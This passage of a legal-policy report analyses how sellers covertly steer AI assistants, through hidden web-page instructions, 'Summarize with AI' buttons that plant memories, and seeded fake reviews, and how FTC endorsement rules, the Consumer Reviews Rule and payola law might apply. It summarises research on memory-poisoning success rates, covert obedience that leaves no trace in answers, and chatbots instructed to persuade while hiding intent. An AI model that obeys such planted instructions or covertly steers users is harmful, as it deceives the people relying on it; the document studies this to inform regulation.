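The low success rates for hidden commands are weak evidence about the "Summarize with AI" button, because its prompt arrives as the user's own message and asks for a memory entry rather than an immediate recommendation. The closest measurements come from *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), which planted instructions in documents that a user might give to an assistant, to make it store a false fact about the user. In one of the paper's illustrations, a marketing page makes the assistant remember that the user prefers a particular brand of drinks.

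Across 700 pairings of documents and false memories, GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the memories and Kimi K2.6 stored up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant. It stored the false memory in only 15 of the 200 tests where the memory was meant to change the assistant's actions.

A stored memory matters only if the assistant later retrieves and acts on it. The researchers tested these steps separately and then combined them. When a separate program managed the memory, the planted text changed a later conversation as intended in 41% to 74% of tests, depending on the model.

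These rates may overstate what a financial blog could achieve, because the researchers used automated search to find wording that assistants would store. But the button's request carries the user's authority and looks ordinary, which may make assistants more likely to store it. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test prefilled links, and Microsoft counted promotional prompts but did not report how often they worked, so the buttons' effect is still unknown.

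Planted memories can also last. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traced a case in which an instruction that entered an agent's memory in the first session was still among the memories supplied to the agent before the twentieth. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it makes it plausible that a planted memory could last the month between the blog reader's click and his question about savings.

### What users notice

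An assistant can obey an embedded instruction and leave no sign of it in its answer. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls this a covert success and found that it depends on whether the assistant returns to the user's task after carrying out the instruction. The paper reports producing the effect deliberately on four models, though only in single exchanges. The button works in much the same way when it stores a memory and still delivers the summary the reader wanted.

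Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 for everyday tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. The chatbot either had no advertising or worked products into its replies, with or without a "Sponsored" link. Most people who received the advertising noticed products or brands, but many did not recognise them as advertisements. About half of those shown the link did not notice it. Each combination of version and model had only about 30 people, and nobody had to buy anything.

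*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger test with a real choice. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a Kindle catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

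Of the people who used search, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, little more than the 20% expected by chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, still nearly twice the rate for search.

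Few people noticed the persuasion. Among those who used the persuasive chatbot without a label, 22.3% reported any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when the persuasion was concealed. People identified the promoted books with an average accuracy of 17.9% under open persuasion and 9.5% under concealed persuasion, with anyone who noticed nothing scored as zero.

In both experiments the chatbot's operator did the steering, as in the paid-provider case, by giving the model standing instructions to promote certain products. An outside seller's hidden line or fake review is only part of what an assistant reads, so the 61.2% figure is a poor estimate of what such a seller could achieve. In another version of the book experiment, the chatbot listed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, and 26.8% of participants chose one, which was not reliably different from the share who did so with search.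 A hidden line that only changes the order of the results might have a similarly small effect, while an assistant that repeats the praise from five fake reviews is closer to the persuasive chatbot.

The findings on awareness probably carry over better, because they depend on what the user sees. A shopper gets much the same confident answer whether the provider or an outside seller has influenced it. If the seller has fooled the provider too, nobody can add a label.

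### Whether the source matters to the choice

The book experiment also provides some evidence on materiality. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the version they had used. The researchers then revealed which titles were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. In the search group, the share fell by only 1.2 points.

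Most people, then, did not care enough about the steering to give up a book they had already chosen. But they had little at stake, and they might have chosen differently if they had known about the bias beforehand. The drop modestly supports the view that hidden steering matters to some buyers. In the smaller chatbot experiment, people rated replies with unlabelled advertising more highly than replies without it, yet called the practice manipulative once they knew about it. This is weaker evidence for the FTC, because disapproval does not show that anyone would have bought something else.

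ProMarket, an economics publication, described an experiment in which people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products. This suggests that assistants' recommendations influence spending, but it does not isolate the effect of covert steering.

An unfairness claim also depends on whether users could reasonably have protected themselves. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested a simple precaution on 12 models whose operator had told them about sponsoring airlines. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one at about half the price. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it fell from 53% to zero.

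Most users in the book experiment suspected nothing and would have had no reason to take precautions, which weakens any argument a seller could make from this result that steering is easy to avoid. The flight test also gave the models accurate prices for both options, so a table exposed the bad deal. But a shopper who asked for a table of supplements could get one compiled from the seller's five fake reviews.

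## Whether an assistant's recommendation is an endorsement

Fake reviews and planted articles seem to steer assistants more reliably than hidden commands do, so endorsement law may matter as much as the general tests of deception and unfairness. An advertiser that uses an endorsement must make sure it is honest and must disclose any tie to the endorser that the audience would care about but not expect. If an assistant's steered answer counts as an endorsement, the seller that steered it has the same duties.

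### The Endorsement Guides

The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), known as the Endorsement Guides (16 CFR Part 255), explain how the agency interprets Section 5 as it applies to endorsements. They do not have the force of law, so to win a case against a business that ignored them, the FTC would still have to prove a violation of Section 5. But their dozens of examples show advertisers what the agency is likely to challenge.

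Under the Guides, a message is an endorsement if it promotes a product and consumers are likely to believe that it reflects the "opinions, beliefs, findings, or experiences" of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser is the person or body whose view the message appears to reflect. The audience's belief matters more than the endorser's actual opinion. If an actor in an infomercial reads a scripted line saying that a fitness machine is the best he has tried, he is endorsing it, because viewers will take this as his own opinion. An unfamiliar announcer who praises a painkiller on its maker's behalf is not endorsing it, because viewers know the opinion is the maker's.

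If a shopper's assistant reads the mattress maker's hidden line and tells her that the company's mattress is the best choice for side sleepers, the answer promotes a product. Implied praise would also count. When a developer pays a student to play its game on a live stream, the FTC treats him as endorsing the game if he appears to enjoy it. The "Summarize with AI" button also promotes a product. Although the memory entry names no fund, the FTC counts a brand or a company as a product, and the financial blog is both.

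The shopper will also take the answer as the view of someone other than the maker. She could have read the maker's opinion on its website, but she asked an assistant because she wanted a different one. In the experiment with sponsored e-books, few people noticed when a chatbot was promoting something. An answer that attributes the praise to the maker is different, because she then knows where it came from.

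That leaves two questions: whether software can be an endorser, and whether the answer is the seller's advertising at all.

### Can software be an endorser?

The FTC's definition of an endorser lists individuals, groups and institutions, but not software. In 2023 the FTC extended it to anything that appears to be one of these. A commenter suggested more specific wording if the agency only meant virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with social media accounts. The FTC replied that it also meant writers of fake reviews and organizations that do not exist. So an endorser does not have to be real or hold any opinion.

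These endorsers pass for people or institutions, though, while ChatGPT is openly a program. A seller could argue that users treat its answers as search results, which are nobody's opinion. But the word "findings" can cover the result of a comparison whether or not anyone believes in it, and the FTC regards a review website as endorsing the products it reviews. The agency may not need to decide what an assistant is, because the shopper may take the recommendation as coming from the company that runs it, which is an institution, or from the reviewers whose pages it cites. This part of the definition is therefore unlikely to decide a case.

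### Whose message is it?

The seller's best defence is that the recommendation was not its advertising. FTC staff explain in guidance for businesses that a message can be an endorsement only if it is advertising by a marketer or on a marketer's behalf.

The FTC illustrates the distinction with dog food. A customer who buys a new brand with her own money and praises it online is not endorsing it, because nobody can attribute her post to the manufacturer. The same is true if she got a free trial bag through a coupon that the manufacturer arranged with the shop, as long as the manufacturer did not ask for a review. But suppose the manufacturer sends a year's worth of coupons to the owner of a dog with a large online following and asks the owner to feature the brand in the dog's posts. Any post that features the brand is then an endorsement, even though the owner was free to refuse.

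On one reading, an assistant that obeys a hidden instruction speaks for the seller. Like the dog food manufacturer, the mattress maker asked for a recommendation and got one. An endorser need not have agreed to anything, so it does not matter that the assistant could have ignored the instruction or that the provider never agreed to help. A film critic's review becomes an endorsement when the studio quotes it in an advertisement. A stranger's praise also becomes one when an advertiser reposts it, and the advertiser is liable for it.

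On this reading, it also doesn't matter that the maker tricked the assistant. In another of the FTC's examples, a drug company shows a dermatologist an apparently sound study of its acne treatment but withholds a better one that found no significant benefit. When the dermatologist calls the treatment "clinically proven", the company, but not the dermatologist, is liable for the deceptive endorsement.

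The other reading is that the assistant is an independent speaker that the mattress maker misled. In each example supporting the mouthpiece reading, the advertiser either published the endorsement itself or had given the endorser something. The mattress maker did neither. It published its own product page, and the provider's software wrote and delivered the answer. Similarly, if a film studio shows critics a better cut than the one it releases, the public may have a complaint against the studio, but the reviews are still the critics' own and not the studio's advertisements.

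The right reading depends on how much the seller controls. If the hidden line tells the assistant to rank the mattress first and the assistant complies, the maker has decided the ranking, and "mouthpiece" is a fair description. If an assistant reads five fake reviews and concludes that a supplement works, the seller has supplied false evidence to a speaker that assessed it, much as the studio did. The difference is less clear when an assistant repeats the evidence almost word for word, as Baidu's Wenxin did with the "one king and four queens" of road bikes. The button case is also mixed, because the memory entry may be in the blog's words, but the advice comes a month later, in answer to a question the blog's publisher never saw.

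Treating the assistant as the advertiser's mouthpiece works best when embedded commands steer it, though commands are a less reliable method than fake reviews. The FTC does not need this reading for fake reviews, because fake positive reviews are themselves endorsements under its Endorsement Guides. The agency wrote nearly all its examples with human endorsers in mind, so a court could rule either way on whether a recommendation produced by a command is an endorsement.

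Even if an assistant's recommendation is not an endorsement, the seller is still subject to Section 5. The FTC gives the example of an exterminator who buys fake negative reviews of his competitors. Those reviews are not endorsements, but they can still be deceptive.

An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinions or findings, so if a court treats the assistant's answer as an endorsement, the hidden instruction probably makes it a dishonest one. It may be unclear what an assistant's honest finding is, but one can at least ask the same question without the instruction and compare the answers, much as Caville and colleagues compared edited pages with unedited ones.

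The FTC also expects more of experts. If an advertisement implies that an expert compared several products, the expert must have done so and found the endorsed product at least as good as the others. An assistant that users regard as an expert would fail that test if it offered a comparison of ten mattresses but followed a single maker's instruction.

### A connection without a payment

The duty to disclose is harder to apply. A material connection is a tie between advertiser and endorser that could change how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. Under the Guides, such a tie needs disclosure if a significant minority of the audience does not understand or expect it. People who expect a tie are not deceived when it goes unmentioned. Viewers assume that food companies pay the film stars in their commercials, for example, so the commercials need not say so. In a lawsuit, the FTC would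 have to prove that a connection was material, and it declined a request to make businesses prove the opposite.

In the button, hidden-text and seeded-source cases, the seller gives nothing to the assistant or its provider. There could still be a connection to disclose, because a connection need not involve money. According to FTC staff, authors who agree to review each other's books have one, and so does a restaurant customer who learns before giving an opinion that he could appear in a television advertisement. Friendship, family and employment can count too. All of these give the endorser an incentive to be favorable, but a hidden instruction gives an assistant no such incentive. The mattress maker has no relationship with the assistant to disclose, unless the hidden instruction itself counts as one.

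Yet the shopper would want to know about the instruction at least as much as about a payment.

A woodworker who receives an expensive lathe from its manufacturer and praises it online may be sincere, but his viewers need to know about the gift to decide whether to discount his praise. Disclosure is not always enough, however. If a manufacturer pays customers $20 each for positive reviews, the FTC considers the reviews deceptive even if they mention the money, because the manufacturer required praise as a condition of payment rather than merely encouraging it.

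When a seller writes its own review under an invented name, the FTC objects because no real user wrote it and it reflects nobody's honest experience. There is no endorser whose connection to the seller could be disclosed. If the seller disclosed that it wrote the review itself, the review would become ordinary advertising.

A ranking site that sells its top places is a different case, because the site is a real third party and the payment distorts its judgment. According to the FTC, both the site and the manufacturer that pays it can be liable. FTC staff say a site may sell advertising space if the ads are obvious and the sales do not affect which products it reviews, what it writes or how prominently the reviews appear.

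To the shopper, an assistant that follows a hidden instruction looks like an honest ranking site, but the seller has dictated the result, as in a fake review. If the mattress maker broke into a ranking site's database and moved itself to first place, no money would change hands, and few people would call the problem an undisclosed connection. The problem would be that the ranking was no longer the site's own. The hidden instruction has much the same effect, so the FTC would do better to argue that the recommendation does not reflect the assistant's findings than that the maker failed to disclose a tie. The instruction to rank the mattress first also resembles the $20 payment, because it rules out an unfavourable result.

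The FTC does not need that argument when the hotel chain pays the assistant's provider, because the payment is plainly a material connection. The assistant is then in the same position as the paid ranking site.

The button can also lead the assistant to repeat a recommendation without the disclosure that the blog made. For example, the financial blog might earn commission on the funds it recommends and say so next to its links, as FTC staff advise. In one of the FTC's examples, a clinic that reposts a tennis player's endorsement has to make sure that the repost carries a disclosure. The clinic can do this because it controls its own post, but the blog does not control the assistant's answer.

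### The Consumer Reviews Rule

Fake reviews are also subject to a binding regulation, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), or Consumer Reviews Rule (16 CFR Part 465), which took effect on October 21, 2024. The FTC wanted the rule partly to make fake reviews more expensive. The Supreme Court had held in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. FTC* that the agency could not obtain refunds for consumers under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, and the main remaining route to refunds took two steps. When a business violates a rule, the FTC can seek refunds in a single proceeding and also ask for civil penalties.

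The Rule's provisions differ in what a business must have known. The table covers the provisions most relevant to AI assistants and is based on the text attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025).

| Section | What a business may not do | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| 465.2(a) | Write, create or sell a fake review or testimonial | None stated |
| 465.2(b) | Buy a fake review of itself or its products, or spread a fake testimonial about them | Knew or should have known |
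| 465.2(c) | Get fake reviews from its own staff, agents or their close relatives for other websites | Knew or should have known |
| 465.4 | Offer rewards for reviews that must be positive, or must be negative | None stated |
| 465.6 | Present a website or organization it controls as an independent reviewer of products like its own | None stated |

A review or testimonial is fake if it misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was like. Other provisions cover undisclosed reviews by insiders, the suppression of bad reviews, and the trade in fake followers.

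The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). It did not rise in 2026 because the White House budget office cancelled that year's adjustments for lack of an October 2025 inflation figure (Federal Register, 2026). If a court counted each of the supplement company's five fake reviews as one violation, the maximum would be $265,440. The National Law Review notes that these penalties apply to knowing violations, so a business that should have known a review was fake, but didn't, could break the Rule and still contest the penalty. Consumers and competitors cannot sue under the Rule.

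How well the Rule covers the supplement company depends on what the company planted. The Rule defines consumer reviews as evaluations by real or purported customers on a site that exists at least partly to collect them. If the company invented customers and posted their praise on review platforms, it wrote fake consumer reviews, and an agency that wrote or sold them would also violate the Rule. If the company set up websites presented as independent testers, the provision on controlled sites applies. The FTC cites its 2017 case against trampoline sellers who also ran review sites and claimed that the ratings there were independent. It had to bring that case under Section 5, but the same conduct could now lead to civil penalties.

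Articles on blogs that the company does not control are harder cases. If the blogger falsely claims to have taken the supplement for six weeks, the article is a fake testimonial. But a paid list of the ten best supplements that doesn't claim personal use is probably neither a review nor a testimonial under the Rule, and the company does not own the site. An American network that relied on ranked lists, as the Chinese one increasingly did, might therefore avoid much of the Rule. Under the Guides, however, the payments would still be material connections that readers do not expect.

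A page on which the mattress maker openly ranks its own mattress first is probably outside the Rule as well, because the maker does not present the ranking as independent. An assistant might still cite the page as a ranking without mentioning who wrote it.

The Rule is a poor fit for the hidden-text case. A line that tells assistants to rank a mattress first is not presented as a customer's evaluation. Shoppers cannot see it, so they cannot mistake it for one, and the maker does not control the assistant that gives the opinion. The outcome might be different if the maker hid praise from an invented customer and the assistant repeated it as a real buyer's experience. The FTC could then argue that the maker had caused the spread of a fake testimonial. On this view, the Rule would cover a hidden false testimonial but not a hidden instruction to rank a product first, a distinction that makes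 little sense from the shopper's perspective.

If the sleep forum collects evaluations of mattresses, a visible comment from a made-up satisfied customer would be a fake review. A bare instruction hidden in a comment would not be, because it isn't a customer's evaluation, and neither is the button's request to remember a blog as a trusted source.

For hidden instructions and buttons, then, the FTC would have to rely on Section 5, usually without civil penalties for a first offence. The definition of an endorsement can matter, however, if the agency has sent a business a formal Notice of Penalty Offenses about endorsement practices. FTC staff explain that if the business then engages in certain deceptive endorsement practices, the agency can seek substantial penalties. A seller that had received such a notice would have good reason to insist that an assistant's answer is not an endorsement.

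### Enforcement so far

The FTC took its first public step under the Rule on December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Mondaq dates the decision to drop the Rytr order to the same day, so the FTC seems more interested in businesses that use fake reviews than in software that can write them.

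In April 2026 the FTC charged TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly help children grow taller. It alleged that TruHeight's employees had written several thousand of the five-star reviews on the company's website, that the company had offered customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews, and that it had used bots to post comments under false profiles. TruHeight settled, and the final order imposed a $4 million judgment. The FTC suspended all but $750,000 of it because the company and its two owners could not pay the full amount.

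Fake reviews were also part of larger fraud cases. On October 22, 2026, the FTC (2026) announced a lawsuit over fake reviews and deceptive advertisements in an alleged government impersonation scheme. Newsroom America (2026) reported that a federal court had halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which the agency accused of defrauding people who sought help with sextortion and using deceptive reviews. It also reported that the retailer SHEIN agreed in November to pay $100 million over several practices, including suppressing negative reviews.

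A lawsuit from May 2026 comes closest to the seeded-source case. The Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that sells home repairs. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026), the company created thousands of online profiles for local repair firms that did not exist, including an electrician listed at the address of a doughnut shop. The company or people acting for it allegedly invented customers to praise these firms, in some cases using photographs of real people, such as a professor in North Carolina. The FTC alleges that the company deceived well over 100,000 people and used made-up five-star reviews to dilute genuine one-star ones.

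The allegations describe a seller that planted false information partly for software to find. The company allegedly used search optimization to push its profiles towards the top of Google's results, where people read the false names and ratings themselves. Someone who asks an assistant for an electrician may never open the profiles. That would complicate a general deception claim, but it should matter less under the Consumer Reviews Rule, which prohibits a business from writing a fake review whether people read it directly or through an assistant.

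## Payola law and secret payment for what seems a free choice

Radio listeners assume that a station freely chose the songs it plays, much as a shopper assumes that her assistant compared the mattresses. American law has dealt with secret payments for airplay since the early days of radio. Those who make or accept such payments must tell the station, which must announce them on air. The law could be a model for AI assistants, but it depends on the parties knowing and dealing with one another.

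### The scandal of 1959

Paying performers to favour a song is older than broadcasting. Maloney's lecture notes *Payola*, which draw on the economist Ronald Coase, trace the practice to the mid-1800s, when the London publisher Novello had family members sing the songs whose sheet music it sold. By the 1950s record companies were paying disc jockeys. A mid-level disc jockey typically got $50 a week per record for a minimum number of plays, according to Performing Songwriter's *Alan Freed and the Radio Payola Scandal*.

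In November 1959 a House subcommittee investigating rigged television quiz shows heard from a Pennsylvania department store owner. He had paid $10,000 to get an employee onto a show as a contestant, so the employee could mention the store to a national audience. Disc jockeys also admitted taking money to play records. In *Deceptive Practices in Broadcasting Media* (1959), a U.S. Department of Justice report to President Eisenhower, Attorney General William Rogers explained that a disc jockey who hides such a payment gives listeners the impression that he is playing the record for its merit.

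The FTC acted before Congress did. On December 6, 1959, it filed complaints against three record companies and six distributors, and it obtained a consent decree in one case nine days later. It treated payola as a kind of commercial bribery that was also an unfair and deceptive practice, so it did not need a broadcasting law. It pursued the companies that paid, which was its usual approach. Rogers noted that in false advertising cases the agency generally pursued the advertiser, not the broadcaster.

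These complaints are a useful precedent for a case against the supplement company that commissions five seemingly independent reviews, because that company also pays people to pretend they chose freely. They are less useful against the mattress maker that hides text on its own page, because it has paid nobody.

Rogers thought the agencies already had most of the powers they needed, but he found a gap in the criminal law. It was a crime for a station to take money for a broadcast without announcing it, but not for an employee to take the money without the station's knowledge. In February 1960 Eisenhower called payola an issue of public morality, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, proposed making it a crime, according to *The Payola scandal heats up*. Congress passed a law that September.

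### What a station must announce

The U.S. Congress' *Communications Act Amendments, 1960* (1960) rewrote a 1927 announcement rule that is now section 317 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. § 317). If anyone directly or indirectly gives or promises a station money, services or anything else of value to broadcast material, the station must say during the broadcast who paid for or supplied it. The payment is legal if the station announces it, so a record company can buy airtime for a song. Under FCC rules, an ordinary commercial needs no separate announcement if the product's name makes the sponsor obvious.

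Section 317 does not require an announcement when a supplier provides things free, or almost free, for use in a broadcast. An announcement is required if the supplier provides them in return for a mention of a brand that goes beyond what their use reasonably calls for. For example, a car maker could lend its cars to a television drama without an announcement, but not if the actors had to praise the brakes in return.

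The rule is stricter for programmes on politics or controversial issues. If someone supplies a film, script or similar material free to induce a station to broadcast such a programme, the FCC may require an announcement, even without any mention of a brand. A lobby group's free film can therefore require an announcement even though a furniture company's free sofa would not.

Because a station can only announce what it knows about, Section 317 requires it to use "reasonable diligence" to get the necessary information from its employees and from the people it deals with directly on a programme. The FCC may waive the announcement when the public interest does not require it.

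### Reporting payments to the station

47 U.S.C. § 508 covers payments that a station might otherwise not know about. A disc jockey who accepts money to play a record must tell the station before the broadcast, and so must the company that pays him. The same applies to people who make programmes. If a soft drink company pays a scriptwriter to put its drink into a scene, both must tell the scriptwriter's employer, the person for whom the programme is being made, or the station. Anyone who supplies the programme to someone else must tell the recipient about any such payments they know of. A station that receives such a report must make the same announcement as if it had been paid itself.

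Each violation of these reporting rules can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* lists the same maximum in 2026.

Payola law makes it a crime not to disclose the payment. A prosecutor does not have to show that listeners were misled, or that the station would not have played the record anyway. In cases about assistants, having less to prove would be a considerable advantage over Section 5 of the FTC Act.

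### Why the law does not reach assistants

Both sections apply to material broadcast by a "radio station", a term that includes television stations. An FCC rule imposes similar duties on cable operators for programmes they originate. ChatGPT's answers are neither broadcasts nor cable programmes. Congress has not widened section 317 to cover websites or streaming services, and the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* lists only one change since 1960, an updated cross-reference.

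Payola law's connection to broadcasting has a basis in licensing. Congress licensed stations because there were too few frequencies for everyone, and Rogers described a broadcaster as a trustee for the public. The licence gives the FCC power over a station that it does not have over an AI company or a blogger.

Online sponsor disclosure is mainly the FTC's responsibility. In 2024 the broadcast lawyer David Oxenford warned podcasters that the FTC's endorsement rules apply to them too and can be stricter than the FCC's (Oxenford (2024), in *Podcasters and Broadcasters*). He noted that Google and a broadcaster had faced penalties over disc jockeys who promoted Pixel phones they had not used. The FCC's rules would have required the station to name Google as the sponsor, but the FTC also considered whether the praise was honest.

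Plaintiffs and investigators have recently used the word "payola" for recommendations made by software. In November 2025 a Spotify subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued the company over Discovery Mode, a feature that allegedly lets record labels accept lower royalties in return for more visibility. In her complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), she called this a modern form of pay-for-play and argued that Spotify deceived users by describing its playlists as personalized when hidden commercial deals helped to shape them. Spotify called the lawsuit "nonsense", according to the Music Business Worldwide headline *Spotify calls 'payola' lawsuit 'nonsense' as class action targets playlist practices*.

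No court has decided who is right. On April 30, 2026, Judge John Koeltl sent the dispute to private arbitration because Capolongo had agreed to Spotify's terms of use. He also dismissed her claims on behalf of other subscribers. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit* reports that she sought about $5 to $21 for herself, too little for most people to pursue alone. By June the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow was recruiting Spotify users with individual claims, saying they might be entitled to $500 or more. Users of an assistant whose terms contain a similar arbitration clause would have the same difficulty bringing a class action.

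State officials don't have to arbitrate. On April 22, 2026, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into whether Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music made undisclosed deals to promote particular music in playlists or recommendations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas AG accuses music platforms of accepting bribes to promote artists*. *Texas AG's Payola Theory May Reach Beyond Music Platforms* (Frankel, Cobb and Wulf, 2026) explains that Paxton is using his consumer protection powers. The law firm Benesch warns that any company that makes money from rankings or visibility could face a similar investigation.

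In these disputes, "payola" therefore refers to an alleged deception, and nobody has to show a violation of sections 317 and 508. If the theory succeeds, it would plainly matter to a provider that secretly took money from a hotel chain. It would matter less in the button, hidden-text and seeded-source cases, because the provider receives nothing. But payola law has sometimes treated a broadcaster as paid even when no money changed hands.

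### Promotional footage that stations aired for free

A video news release is footage that a company produces in the style of a news report and gives to stations to use as they like. It is the closest thing in broadcasting to an article planted for an AI assistant to find. The company wants publicity, the station wants material, and viewers think the footage is the station's own reporting.

In September 2006 CN8, a regional cable channel affiliated with Comcast, aired parts of a video news release for Nelson's Rescue Sleep, a sleep aid, without naming the source. Two advocacy groups, Free Press and the Center for Media and Democracy, complained. A year later the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2007) proposed a $4,000 fine. Within a week the agency proposed another $16,000 in fines for CN8's use of four more releases.

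Comcast replied that it had received no "consideration, benefit or payment", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FCC fines Comcast over video news release* (2007). It also argued that the law did not cover its cable programmes, and that a fine raised First Amendment concerns because journalists had chosen the segments as part of their reporting.

The FCC accepted that CN8 had got the footage free, but decided that the exception for free items didn't cover the segments because, in its view, they drew more attention to the brands than the use of the footage reasonably required. Next TV's *FCC* reports a further argument, that "the VNR itself was the 'valuable consideration'". On this view, the companies paid CN8 in footage. According to JD Supra, the agency later proposed fining two television stations $4,000 each on similar reasoning, relying on a 1975 public notice.

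It is odd to call an advertisement the payment for showing itself, but the footage did have value to CN8, which would otherwise have had to film something or fill the time another way. The notices against Comcast only proposed penalties, and Comcast said it would contest the first, so they are limited authority even for television.

The FCC's reasoning would cover far too much if it were applied to assistants. A provider needs web pages to answer questions and gets most of them free. If a free page counted as payment whenever it promoted a brand more than necessary, most product pages would need an announcement.

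The reasoning also fits the hidden line badly. A command to rank a mattress first saves the provider no work and gives it nothing it could use, so it is hard to describe as payment. The five supplement reviews are more like the sleep-aid footage, because they seem to supply useful information on a subject where the assistant might otherwise find little. But CN8 presumably knew whose footage it was using and could have named the company on screen, while the provider does not know that one company is behind all five reviews.

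### How far a duty to ask can go

A law could require AI providers to check for secret payments. The main decision on how much checking a broadcaster must do is the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022). The FCC was concerned that the Chinese and Russian governments were secretly leasing time on American radio to broadcast propaganda. In 2021 it ordered stations to ask anyone leasing airtime whether they were acting for a foreign government, and to check the answer against two federal sources.

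The court struck down the checking requirement. Judge Walker wrote that section 317 imposes "a duty of inquiry, not a duty of investigation". A station must ask its employees and sponsors, but it is not responsible if they lie and does not have to consult anyone else.

The FCC then changed its rule so that a station can ask the lessee either to sign a certificate or to search the government databases for its own name and send a screenshot. The D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025) upheld the new rule because the station still only has to ask. The rule also makes stations ask whether the lessee knows of any foreign government involved earlier in the production or distribution of the programme. The broadcasters challenged that part too late, so the court did not decide whether the FCC had the power to require it.

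The Yale Journal on Regulation article *NAB v. FCC* criticizes the 2022 decision, arguing that Congress wrote the diligence requirement with disc jockeys in mind and may have meant the questions to employees and sponsors as a minimum, to which the FCC could add. The article also calls relying on a sponsor's honesty hazardous when the sponsor may be a front for a foreign government. The same problem would arise with AI assistants, since a company that hides text in white letters is unlikely to answer honestly about it.

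Both decisions relied partly on the wording of section 317, so Congress could write a stronger duty for AI providers, but that duty would have to satisfy the First Amendment. In 2025 the court accepted the FCC's disclosure rule because the government had a strong interest in exposing foreign propaganda and the burden was small, essentially a one-page form or a screenshot. A duty to investigate the funding of every page an assistant reads would be far more burdensome, usually for a less urgent reason.

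### A paid blogger and a broken chain

Suppose the mattress maker pays a home-furnishing blogger $1,000 to publish a favourable review. The page includes a hidden line telling assistants to recommend the mattress. A search company copies the page into its index, and an assistant retrieves it and recommends the mattress to the shopper. Suppose also that Congress has copied sections 317 and 508, replacing "station" with "provider" and "broadcast" with "answer".

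| Party | Duty under the copied law | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Mattress maker | Report the $1,000 before the page goes online | It has no dealings with any provider |
| Blogger | Report the same payment | She works for herself and does not know which assistants will read the page |
| Search company | Pass on any payment it knows about | It copied the page automatically and knows of none |
| Provider | Ask its employees and the search company, and announce any payment they report | It hears of no payment, so it announces nothing |

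The chain of disclosure breaks between the blogger and the search company. Broadcast programmes usually pass from one business to another by agreement, so each business knows whom to tell. The search company took the blogger's page without an agreement, and the provider has no dealings with her or the mattress maker.

A law copied from section 508 would also have a loophole, because section 508 lets the people involved in a payment report it to the person for whom the programme is being made. The mattress maker commissioned the review, so the blogger could argue that she complied by telling the maker about its own payment.

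Congress could repair the reporting chain by letting the blogger report the payment on the page itself, in a standard label that software can read. Section 508 already allows something similar by counting an announcement in the programme as the required report. The parties wouldn't need to know one another, because the search company would copy the label along with the page. The provider could then tell the shopper about the payment or give the review less weight.

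A maker that hides an instruction would probably also omit the label, but the omission would then be an offence in itself. An investigator would need only a record of the payment and a copy of the page, and would not have to prove that an assistant followed the instruction or that a shopper bought the mattress. The blogger would be liable too, which would give her a reason to refuse the job or to report the maker once an investigation began.

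The duty would be most useful against agencies that sell articles in bulk, like the Chinese network that Tang and colleagues traced. An agency that large would have many clients and payments to hide, and one cooperative employee could expose thousands of unlabeled articles.

A reporting duty would do nothing about covert steering that involves no payment to an outsider. The financial blog can add a free "Summarize with AI" button to its own site, and the mattress maker's staff can write a hidden line on its product page. Congress could count the staff's wages as reportable payments, but then every company website would need a label. If the maker pays an agency to hide the line in a comment on the sleep forum, there is a payment to report, and the forum's owner could delete the comment after learning of the payment. But an agency willing to hide the text is unlikely to tell the owner, so here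 too the law would mainly make it easier to punish the agency afterwards.

Payola-style rules would also burden honest publishers. Many bloggers earn commissions or accept free products, and a prison sentence is a harsh penalty for forgetting a label. If assistants gave less weight to labelled pages, a blogger who disclosed her payments could lose readers to one who did not. Shoppers might also learn to ignore payment notices if half the sources behind every answer carried one.

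These burdens make a duty on every web publisher hard to justify. A duty limited to the businesses that sell placements and the clients that buy them would avoid most of these burdens and still cover the trade in bulk articles.

### Coase's case for payola

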